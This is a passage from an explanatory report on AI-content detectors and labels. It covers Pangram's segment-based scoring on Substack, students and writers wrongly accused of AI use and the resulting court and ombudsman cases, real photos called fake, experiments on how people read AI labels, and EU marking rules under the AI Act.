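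A critic accused deBoer of using AI in a year-old essay and pointed to a section of about 300 words, which Pangram rated 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer, who says he publishes nothing that AI has written or edited, then submitted the full essay of about 5,000 words to Pangram, which rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the 300-word section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human as well.

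These verdicts can't all be right, no matter who wrote the essay, so an auditor can use contradictions like these to prove that a detector made a mistake without establishing the author. The contradictions don't show which verdict was wrong, and the main evidence that a human wrote the section is deBoer's word. They also don't show how often such mistakes happen, because he examined this section only after someone had singled it out.

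deBoer also mixed human and AI text on purpose. He took 239 words that he had written in 2017 and added 71 words by ChatGPT. AI had written 23% of the result, but Pangram reported 100%. In dozens of similar trials he never got a figure between 0% and 100%.

Spero replied in the comments that the version then in use, Pangram 3.3, divided a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gave each segment one label. If 50 words of a 200-word segment were AI-generated, Pangram might label all 200 as AI. He said this was not ideal and that the next version should be much better.

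His explanation accounts for the mixed paragraph, since 310 words can fit into a single segment, and it may also account for the essay. A 5,000-word text has about 14 to 33 segments, so one AI verdict would have produced a score of 3% to 7%, but the essay scored zero. Perhaps the segment boundaries fell in different places when deBoer submitted the whole essay, so Pangram judged the suspect sentences together with others that looked more human.

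The percentages on Substack are easy to misread because they are based on segments of text. A 120-word comment is shorter than one segment, so its score will almost always be 0% or 100%. A 500-word post has two or three segments. If it has two, a score of 50% would mean that one was classified as AI, not that AI wrote half the sentences. Tech Trenches found no explanation of this in Substack's materials.

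A detector's score for the same text can change over time. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) says she wrote a post in her phone's notes app, far from the city and with barely any internet connection. Pangram flagged it, and after she cut and shortened sentences it still scored 67% AI, as would be expected if two of three segments were labeled AI. She switched scanning off, and months later the same text scored 100% human. Nobody else has checked her account, but an update to the detector could explain the change. Two readers who scanned the post at different times would have formed opposite opinions of her honesty.

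Pangram can be less accurate on texts shorter than Substack's 100-word minimum. For *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) submitted transcripts of things she had said in meetings directly to Pangram, and two of them, of 52 and 65 words, scored 100% AI. Substack's minimum would have excluded both, which is a good reason to have one, but it is still shorter than the segments Pangram normally judges.

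### The defence, and what it leaves unmeasured

deBoer also spent about fifteen minutes writing a 100-word paragraph that Pangram would mistake for AI, and succeeded. Spero answered that people can fool any classifier on purpose, just as a gun-shaped object in a bag will set off an airport scanner. He wants critics to keep such cases apart from the false positive rate among ordinary writers. He is right about the rate, since a paragraph designed to trip the detector shows nothing about how often normal writing does so.

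deBoer's reply is that he was imitating features some people use naturally, such as writers with a formulaic style or those working in a second language. Liam Dugan, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI detection, makes a similar point in Requarth's article: wrong flags fall disproportionately on people who happen to write like AI. The Brussels theses offer some reassurance about non-native speakers, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a small group with an unusual style.

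Tech Trenches objects to the airport comparison for another reason. When an airport scanner sounds an alarm, a guard opens the bag, but on Substack nobody checks a score before a reader acts on it. Substack's defence is that a score has few automatic consequences. A spokesperson told 404 Media that scans do not affect which posts the platform promotes, and Best says they help readers make up their own minds. Spero likewise thinks a score should prompt an investigation rather than settle the question. But a reader can post a screenshot of the score, and Agents of Influence expects the people most eager to scan a writer's work to be those who have already decided that she cheated.

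Keeping the result private also makes mistakes harder to count. If a reader gets a wrong flag and quietly unsubscribes, the writer may never learn that anyone scanned her work, and so may never report the mistake.

Requarth compares this with medicine, where manufacturers must keep reporting a drug's side effects after it passes its trials. He knows of no plan by Substack or Pangram to estimate error rates in actual use. The partnership came together quickly. Spero and Best first met in June, about a month before the launch, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026).

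Substack could measure the false positive rate on its own archive, ideally using posts from 2022 published before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Pangram takes its human training examples from 2021 and earlier, so its detector should not have seen these posts. Reagle paid about $30 to scan 578 student responses. At that price, scanning 30,000 posts, enough to test a rate of 1 in 10,000, would cost about $1,600, or several times that for long newsletters. Substack could also compare error rates for posts of different lengths and check whether the false positives are concentrated among a few authors.

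## Reported cases of people and real footage wrongly called AI

People usually find out that a detector flagged their work when someone acts on the result by failing their essay, hiding their post or turning down their work. A writer on Substack may never learn that a reader's scan wrongly flagged her. A few of the people who do find out appeal, sue or talk to a journalist. Their cases prove that wrong flags happen and do harm, and they show how an institution gets from a score to a punishment, but they don't show how often wrong flags happen.

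### Students accused by their universities

Orion Newby, who has autism, began his first year at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024. That November he submitted an essay for a world civilization course, after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme for autistic students. Turnitin's detector gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for misconduct. Newby denied that AI had written it, though according to the professor he said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar but can also generate text.

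Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to decide for itself, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest". Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

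Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 a judge of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled the finding (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and step in only when a decision is arbitrary or breaks the university's own rules. The judge found that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his parents' results and let one official decide both the case and the appeal. She ordered Adelphi to clear his record but did not grant his request for a tuition refund.

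The ruling does not settle whether Turnitin was wrong. Scores of 0% and 100% for the same essay can't both be right, but the judge didn't need to choose between them. A 0% score is also weak evidence that a person wrote the essay if the detector that gave it often misses AI text.

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* is a set of six anonymous case summaries from July 2025.

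| What started the case | OIA's decision | What the summary stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected AI text in an essay by a student with autism | Upheld | Panel did not properly consider the student's planning notes |
| Turnitin flag, international student | Upheld | University shared no evidence before the oral exam |
| Turnitin flag, international student | Partly upheld | Panel misreported what the student had said |
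| Turnitin flag and false references | Settled | University did not explain why it rejected the student's evidence |
| Concerns about a dissertation | Not upheld | Student had admitted using AI |
| Student's own detector flagged a marker's feedback | Not upheld | University denied using AI and said markers used a template |

In the first case, the student gave the panel details of their planning and notes but could not attend the hearing because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, gave it zero and capped the mark for any second attempt. On appeal, the student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. The OIA found that the panel had not relied only on the software, but had withheld some of its comparison material from the student and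 given too few reasons. The university reconsidered and found no misconduct. Both flags may have been errors caused by the student's writing style, since detectors can make more mistakes on some styles than others.

The student in the partly upheld case, a non-native speaker of English, said in an oral exam that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. It had not asked for notes and drafts, although its rules required it to, and had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA did accept a separate finding that someone else had helped too much with the work.

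*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) calls such cases the predictable result of unreliable tools. That may be true, but the OIA criticised how the universities handled the evidence and did not find that a detector had misjudged a text.

Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University (ACU), was on her final-year placement and applying for graduate jobs when she received an email accusing her of using AI. The university took six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is part of the reason she did not get a graduate position. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, also describes a paramedic student whose essay a detector had rated 84% AI-written. He sent the university dozens of pages of evidence. When he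 asked what further evidence it had against him, it sent him a copy of his own essay without the highlighting.

A Russian university expelled a linguistics student over her final thesis. Her supervisor had run it through the plagiarism checker Antiplagiat.VUZ and reported a small amount of generated text on several pages, without giving a percentage. The student revised the thesis, but the university rejected it as late and emailed her notice of her expulsion. According to RAPSI's *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026) ("Court finds student's expulsion over suspected AI use unlawful"), she argued that the reports had classified the same passage both as AI-generated and as human. A court ordered the university to reinstate her, let her defend the thesis and pay her 60,000 roubles. The Supreme Court of Tatarstan, a Russian republic, upheld the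 decision, reasoning that a probabilistic report could not be the only proof of dishonesty when nobody with the necessary expertise had checked it.

### A hidden post and a lost commission

A Chinese platform hid a 200-word post in which a user named Tang advised people to learn to drive during their holidays. The platform classified the post as unlabelled AI content and banned him for a day. His appeal failed, and he sued for breach of contract, saying he had written the post himself.

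The Beijing Internet Court agreed that the platform could check for AI content and act on what it found, because its terms required users to label such content. The court held that users should normally first offer some evidence of authorship, such as a manuscript or source file. But Tang had written his post on the spot, so no such evidence could exist. Because the platform controlled the algorithm, it had to explain the algorithm's result. The platform produced only the algorithm's official registration details, which the court could not connect to the dispute.

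The platform's human reviewers had looked for strong signs of human emotion in the post, a test the court found unscientific and unconvincing. Advice about driving lessons would fail that test even if a person wrote it. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records, according to the National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The court published the case as an example for others, but it isn't a binding precedent.

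Freelance writers have no comparable remedy. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client who wanted a book proposal. The client replied that several AI detectors had flagged it. McGraw said she had written it all herself, but the client hired someone else.

The client told the broadcaster NPR that she chose the other writer for experience and fit, not because of the detectors' results. McGraw, whom the client paid for the sample, believes the results decided it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) gives both accounts, and an outsider can't tell which is right. A client needs no reason to turn a writer down, so McGraw has no formal finding or record to challenge. She now avoids dashes and certain phrases, and sometimes leaves out commas, to make her work look more human.

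The evidence for a mistake is stronger in the case of Janelle Shane, a science blogger. In late 2022 she tested excerpts from her own 2019 book about AI, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. A possible explanation from Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is that many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and text from the model's own training data scores as unusually predictable. A detector could therefore wrongly flag a published author because an AI company had trained its model on her book. McGraw's unpublished sample would not have had this problem, but her style could still have triggered a detector.

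### From a score to a verdict

Turnitin warns that its AI score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and many universities have adopted the same rule but don't always follow it. The deputy vice-chancellor of Australian Catholic University (ACU) said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC suggest that staff regularly relied on the report alone. ACU's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, advised caution with the score and asked lecturers for supporting evidence. Lecturers may have found this evidence hard to get because text written by a chatbot, unlike plagiarized text, has no original source to show.

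When the university has no further evidence, the student often has to find some. ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The OIA's *Casework note* rejects this approach and holds the university responsible for proving the charge. The Beijing court, by contrast, expects most authors to offer some evidence first. That may be reasonable for a platform that can't investigate millions of posts and imposed only a one-day ban, but not for a university deciding whether someone gets a degree.

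Students who keep drafts can defend themselves much better. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, a law student accused of using AI for an appellate brief had eight weeks of documents and feedback from her instructor, and the school dropped the case. But drafts help only if the people deciding the case read them, and the panel in the first OIA case failed to consider the student's planning properly. People who write in one sitting, or who throw away their handwritten drafts, also have less evidence than someone who used a chatbot and kept every version.

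Oral exams can also mislead, because students can forget essays they wrote or study a chatbot's essay until they can discuss it well. In the second upheld complaint in the table, the university relied on an oral exam in which the student had not shown a good understanding of the work. The student said that too much time had passed since writing it. The OIA objected that the examiners had tested knowledge of the subject without asking how the student had done the assignment.

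Delay also harms people before anyone has reached a decision. One ACU student learned that the university was allowed well over ten weeks just to issue an allegation. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a student whom the university accused four months after submission, in the middle of the next semester. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* draws on a survey of only 22 students who had gone through a misconduct investigation. The investigations covered every kind of misconduct, so some of the students may have been guilty.

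### When the suspicion was right

In one of the OIA's cases, examiners called a student to an oral exam because of concerns about a dissertation, and the student admitted that AI had helped to write it. The student had not declared this, as the university required. The student got a zero and complained about receiving no credit for being honest. The OIA sided with the university, which had clear rules and had considered the student's draft notes and explanations. It is unclear from the summary whether a detector had raised the concerns, so the case is better evidence for asking students about their work than for using detectors. Students who admit using AI rarely have grounds for a complaint or a news story, which may explain why such admissions are hard to find in published cases.

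The most thoroughly contested case went against the student. In December 2023, a university in Dubai accused a master's student of submitting a law thesis that was not his own. In February 2024, an investigator reported that AI had generated parts of it and that he had copied other passages without crediting the sources, and a university committee then dismissed him. He challenged the dismissal in three courts, arguing in the last that AI detectors were unreliable. An expert appointed by the appeal court found invented legal references and nonexistent court rulings. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's highest court upheld the dismissal because doubts about detectors did not weaken this other evidence (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, Gulf News).

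Invented references are better evidence than a detector score because anyone can check them and the accused can answer them one by one, but they don't prove that AI wrote the text. In the OIA's settled case, the university treated false references in a student's essay as a strong sign of AI. The student said the errors came from careless notes on many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA asked why this evidence had not persuaded it.

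Some institutions treat a flag only as a reason to look further. The University at Buffalo requires instructors to have additional evidence before it will find that a student misused AI. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* says it is a mistake to assume that high scores automatically lead to allegations, although students there told UMSU of allegations based largely on the software. Requiring more evidence can prevent a wrongful finding, but the student may still have to face an accusation. A Buffalo senior accused over three assignments based on Turnitin's results had to convince the university that she had not cheated, and then started a petition against the software.

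ACU dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, the University of Waterloo in Canada did so that September, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. Accusations continued at ACU, where months later a student complained online of being accused of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate. Without a detector, teachers there rely on their own suspicions, and nobody has measured how often they wrongly suspect honest students. Aformeziem recommends alternatives such as oral exams and staged submissions, but concedes in reply to a reader that they take more staff time per student.

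Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he had to temporarily stop accepting them. He doesn't use detectors himself but thinks they could help editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. This position suits editors better than universities because an editor can decline a story without explaining why. A wrong suspicion therefore need not damage the author's name, though she still loses the sale.

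### What the cases leave uncounted

Few of the people whom detectors flag appeal or talk to reporters, and those who do are not typical. The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI, even though AI misconduct cases are rising within universities. It suggests that students who get a light penalty, or a chance to learn the rules, may be less likely to complain. Few complaints could therefore mean that flags are accurate, penalties are mild, or students give up.

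Undetected AI work produces no complaints, because no one comes forward to say that a detector wrongly cleared them. In a 2026 survey that Do cites, 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Few of these students are likely to appear in any collection of cases. Reading only about false accusations can therefore make detectors look worse than they are and hide the downside of using none.

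Even an institution's own totals may not reveal its error rate. Internal documents that the ABC saw listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university calls those figures substantially overstated. It says that about a quarter of referrals were dismissed and that AI was involved in about half of confirmed breaches. If the internal figures were right, only about 600 referrals had nothing to do with AI. If all the non-AI breaches came from those referrals, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, and no more than about one in nine AI referrals ended in a confirmed AI breach. Otherwise, the internal figures are wrong or investigators confirmed many AI referrals as other offences. The outcome of a case also doesn't prove whether the student was guilty.

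### Real photographs called fake

Detectors and chatbots have also cast doubt on genuine news pictures. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office published a photograph that it said showed the burned body of a baby. X users then shared a screenshot in which a detector called AI or Not rated the picture as AI-generated. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the picture for 404 Media and found no sign that AI had made it.

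Anyone who wants to discredit a photograph can try one detector after another and publish only the one result that calls it AI. In the test of three image detectors on old Flickr photographs, about one genuine picture in five was wrongly flagged as AI by at least one detector. The label that Meta put on lightly edited photographs in 2024 could also have been used to discredit them.

A chatbot can discredit a real picture without calling it AI-made. In August 2025, the news agency AFP reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, had misidentified an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as a picture of a child in Yemen in 2018. A French member of parliament who had posted the photograph was accused of spreading disinformation. Grok corrected its answer when users challenged it, but repeated the claim about Yemen the next day.

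### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give people who want to deny something true. Once the public knows that AI can fake a recording, a person caught on a real one can say that AI made it. This excuse becomes more believable as more people learn about fakes, so warnings about deepfakes may help the people who use it.

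In August 2024, Donald Trump wrote that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made, although reporters had been there and many other pictures showed the same crowd. In September 2025, he suggested that AI had generated a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window, after officials had treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

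These examples show people trying to benefit from calling real evidence fake, but they don't show whether it works. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested that in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Some participants read reports of real scandals involving politicians, and others watched video of them. Some in each group then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The false statement won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising when participants had read about the scandal, but it made little or no difference when they had watched video.

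The result for video is reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. People who have since seen many convincing fakes may be more willing to accept the excuse. The politicians in the experiments also gave no evidence for their claims. A politician who showed a screenshot of a detector wrongly flagging the footage as AI might persuade more people.

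## Experiments on how people read flags and missing labels

People may believe a detector's verdict more than they should. Psychologists have studied how people interpret imperfect tests since the 1970s, mostly with medical examples. In newer experiments, people see posts with and without AI labels. A label usually makes them believe a post slightly less, whether or not the post is true. There is weaker evidence that unlabeled posts gain credibility when other posts are labeled.

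### Reading a positive result

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues told physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. The answer is about 2%, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for each person who is ill. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer, while 45% said 95%.

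The physicians who said 95% had apparently subtracted the false positive rate from 100% and ignored how rare the disease was, a mistake called base-rate neglect. In 2014, Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. Only 14 (23%) got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer, from 27 people, was again 95% (Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*). The sample was small, but the results were close to those from 36 years earlier.

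People who ignore base rates can still judge flags correctly. If a detector catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a reader who assumes that 95% of flags are right would be correct in a feed where AI makes half of the posts. The same reader would trust flags too much in a family photo group, where AI posts are likely to be rare.

People are better at working out what a positive test result means when they see counts instead of percentages. In experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, about half of the answers were correct with counts, compared with 16% with percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* illustrates their method with a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test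 positive, so 9 of the 98 positive results, or about 9%, are right.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage stressed that counts make the calculation simpler, while others think they help people see that the ill people are a small part of everyone who tested positive. Johnson and Tubau note that counts help little when this relationship is hard to see. Clearer wording may also explain some of the improvement. When Cosmides and Tooby asked the 1978 question using counts, 72% of answers were correct, but they also stated that the test detects every case, which the original question left out.

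A platform would therefore help users little by telling them that its detector wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 human posts, even though that figure is a count. In the example of a million posts, it would be more useful to say that 9,500 of the 19,400 flagged posts were AI-made.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people an AI detector's score and asks how likely it is that AI made the item. Schnell expects most readers to take the score for that probability, which is plausible but apparently untested. Readers might make larger mistakes than the physicians did, because the physicians were given the base rate and someone reading a feed has to guess it. A detector also displays a percentage that looks like the answer, so readers may not realize they need to calculate anything. But people who distrust detectors may discount a high score. In focus groups by Höltervennhoff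 and colleagues, a few participants thought a probability would be hard to interpret, while one group thought it would help users make up their own minds.

### What an AI label does to belief

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample in this research, with 3,861 British adults recruited by random sampling of addresses and surveyed in mid-2024. They all read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

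The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by about 3% of the range. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news.

Half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article, which made the label's effect on perceived accuracy much smaller. Based on the published estimates, the label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. If familiarity does weaken the label's effect, the effect may be smaller now than in mid-2024, when about half of the participants asked had heard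 little or nothing about generative AI.

The experiment also covered only one topic, and people saw the label once, at the end of the article. The label named ChatGPT, so some of the effect may reflect opinions of that product.

In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, labels likewise did not change how persuasive a message was. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that messages about public policies moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label credited AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. People may therefore doubt an AI-made article's accuracy a little and still be persuaded by it.

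### True and human-written headlines

Labels also lower belief in true content. In two American experiments with 4,034 people, Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that people rated headlines credited to AI as less accurate than those credited to humans, and more often mistook true headlines for false when they were credited to AI.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also tested wrong labels. They showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans. Half of the headlines were true, and each story had a version written by a person and one written by ChatGPT. One group saw every AI headline labelled, and another saw the label on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points, so people did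 not treat the two labels as equivalent.

The effect was about the same for true and false headlines and for human and AI ones. Without labels, people rated the ChatGPT headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals on a six-point scale. Labelling the AI headlines lowered their ratings by 0.21 points, which removed almost all of that difference.

In a second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi tested why people rate these headlines lower. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style, and others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no detectable effect in either group. It lowered ratings among participants told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about the same amount among those given no explanation. People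 seem to assume that AI did all the work unless told otherwise. That assumption would be wrong for Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji, which Meta labelled "Made with AI" because he had removed a bin.

The setting may matter too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, which is what social media feeds usually contain.

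All these effects are small, and less consistent for sharing than for belief. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, correctly labelling AI headlines did not significantly reduce willingness to share them, perhaps because few people wanted to share any of the headlines. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that elsewhere, labels stating only an AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but barely changed what people intended to do with them. Labels warning that a post might mislead were better at discouraging sharing.

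### When other posts carry labels

Labels can also affect how people read posts without them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with fact-checkers' warnings. Fact-checkers can examine only some of the false stories online, so a headline without a warning may be true or may be unchecked. A reader who thinks someone may have checked it has a reason to believe it slightly more.

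In the first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online in the US judged 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines, and three-quarters of the false ones carried a red "FALSE" stamp.

| | No warnings | Some false headlines carry warnings |
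|---|---|---|
| **Rated as accurate** | | |
| False headlines with a warning | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| False headlines without one | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| True headlines | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| **Would consider sharing** | | |
| False headlines with a warning | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False headlines without one | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Unmarked headlines gained only about one percentage point in belief, but more in sharing. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the participants asked thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines. In the second, the effect still appeared even though the researchers explained that headlines without a stamp could be either true or unchecked.

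Warnings could therefore do harm overall if they reach too few false stories. In the sharing experiment, a warning lowered the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and leaving one unmarked raised it by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same at any level of coverage, warnings would increase the total sharing of false headlines whenever they covered less than about a third of them. A third is not a reliable threshold, however, because the effects would probably change with coverage. An unmarked headline seems less safe when readers rarely see warnings.

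### Testing the effect with AI labels

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with AI labels and did not find it. In both experiments, unlabelled headlines got about the same ratings whether or not others had AI labels. In the second, they had told participants that any AI headlines would be labelled, which should have made a missing label more reassuring. "False" labels did not raise ratings of unlabelled true headlines either, so part of Pennycook's result did not replicate.

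Höltervennhoff and colleagues did find a side effect of labels when they tested images. Their 24 posts paired real or AI-made pictures with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. One false post used a real photograph to claim that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. People who saw labels believed false claims with real pictures more often, and true claims with AI-made pictures less often, than people who saw none. The labels helped only when a false claim had an AI-made picture. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

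Participants seem to have used the label as a hint that a claim was false, rather than thinking harder about every post as the researchers had hoped. Overall, those who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

The two teams' results may differ because pictures and headlines work differently, or because the effect is so small that it appears in some samples and not in others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything false, or that the labels drew attention to AI and away from ordinary deception. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment.

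The study also leaves open whether labels on other posts make an unlabelled AI fake more credible. When a third of the labels were wrong, people fell for false claims with AI pictures more often than when all labels were correct. That shows the effect of a missing warning, but not that people believed the fakes more than they would have with no labels at all. Altay and Gilardi made that comparison directly, using headlines, and found no difference.

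### A system that makes both mistakes

Wrongly labeling human-written headlines as AI lowered their perceived accuracy by about 2.1 percentage points and people's willingness to share them by 3.6 points. Labeled AI headlines lost about as much, so the harm is split between human and AI posts in about the same proportion as the flags. In the example of a million posts, where 51% of flags are wrong, about half of the total loss of credibility would fall on human authors and the rest on AI posts, including those that are true.

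These figures may understate the harm to an author, because the headlines had no named source and participants judged the claim, not its author. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Rae in which people felt more negatively about creators when they believed AI was involved. A photographer whose picture is valuable because it is real could lose far more than a few points, but these experiments did not measure that.

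A missing label misleads readers most when they overestimate how much AI content the platform catches. Suppose a reader thinks a picture has a 50% chance of being AI-made. If the platform labels 75% of AI pictures and never labels human ones, the chance drops to 20% when the picture has no label. If it labels only 14%, as Instagram did in Indicator's second audit, the chance drops only to 46%. A reader who assumes the 75% rate when the actual rate is 14% will be much too confident that an unlabeled picture is real. Even if she is right that a person took it, that is little evidence that the caption is true.

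Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-check labels no longer made unmarked headlines more credible when three-quarters of the true headlines were stamped "TRUE". The unmarked headlines even lost a little credibility. Höltervennhoff and colleagues likewise suggest certifying authentic material, and point to YouTube, which displays "Captured with a camera" when signed metadata supports it. But a genuine photograph with a false caption could also have a camera record, and people in Höltervennhoff's experiment already believed such posts more when labels were present. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues, whose participants confused the credibility of a picture or video with that of its provenance record.

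## What laws require of detection and what follows from promising too much

Since August 2026, EU and California laws have mainly required AI companies to mark what their own systems make and to offer a tool that finds those marks. Some readers may wrongly believe that the law requires all AI pictures to carry labels, and so take an unlabelled picture for a real one. India and China require more of social media platforms, and their rules also cover AI content that nobody has declared. None of the four sets a maximum false positive rate.

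### The EU: companies must find their own marks

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. AI companies must put machine-readable marks on the text, audio, images and video their systems generate, and make the output detectable as AI-made. Businesses that use AI to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-made. Publishers of AI text on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text. *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026), a comparison of EU and California rules by the law firm Duane Morris, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

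Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. In June, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) described this four-month extension as expected, because EU lawmakers had not yet adopted the amendment that provided for it, the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July. A picture made with one of these older systems in October 2026 may therefore lawfully carry no mark, and it could still be circulating years later.

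The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in June is a voluntary way to comply with the law, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Because no single kind of mark meets all the law's requirements, signatories must mark most content with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. For plain text, a watermark is enough. The marks should survive screenshots, compression, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible.

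Signatories must also offer a free checking tool. If the tool is expensive to run, those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never journalists, researchers, schools or regulators. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together, for example through a shared checker or a public label in the file that shows which tool can read its mark. Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools.

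The Code requires a "high level of reliability" but sets no number. Companies must measure error rates on content of different lengths and kinds, including content their systems did not make. Until official benchmarks exist, they may use their own tests. A company could call a 1% false positive rate "high reliability", although about half of its flags would be wrong if 1% of posts were AI-made. The lack of a number matters less for watermarks than for classifiers, because the operator of a text watermark can set a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. For picture watermarks, the measured rate depends on which unmarked pictures the company tests.

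Text watermarks can be weak in short or predictable passages, so the Code lets companies withhold detection results from the public for now and show them only to verified experts, including educational organisations. A university could therefore get results that are treated under the Code as too likely to mislead the public, and it is one of the few users with a reason to use them against a particular person.

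Classifiers are optional under the Code, so a company can comply without being able to recognise its own content once someone has removed the marks. Article 50 doesn't require social networks to look for AI posts, and the Code only encourages them to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May point out that if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and it spreads, it may be unclear whether the AI company or the platform is liable. Large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, but nobody yet knows whether offering uploaders an AI label would satisfy it.

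### California: from detection to verification

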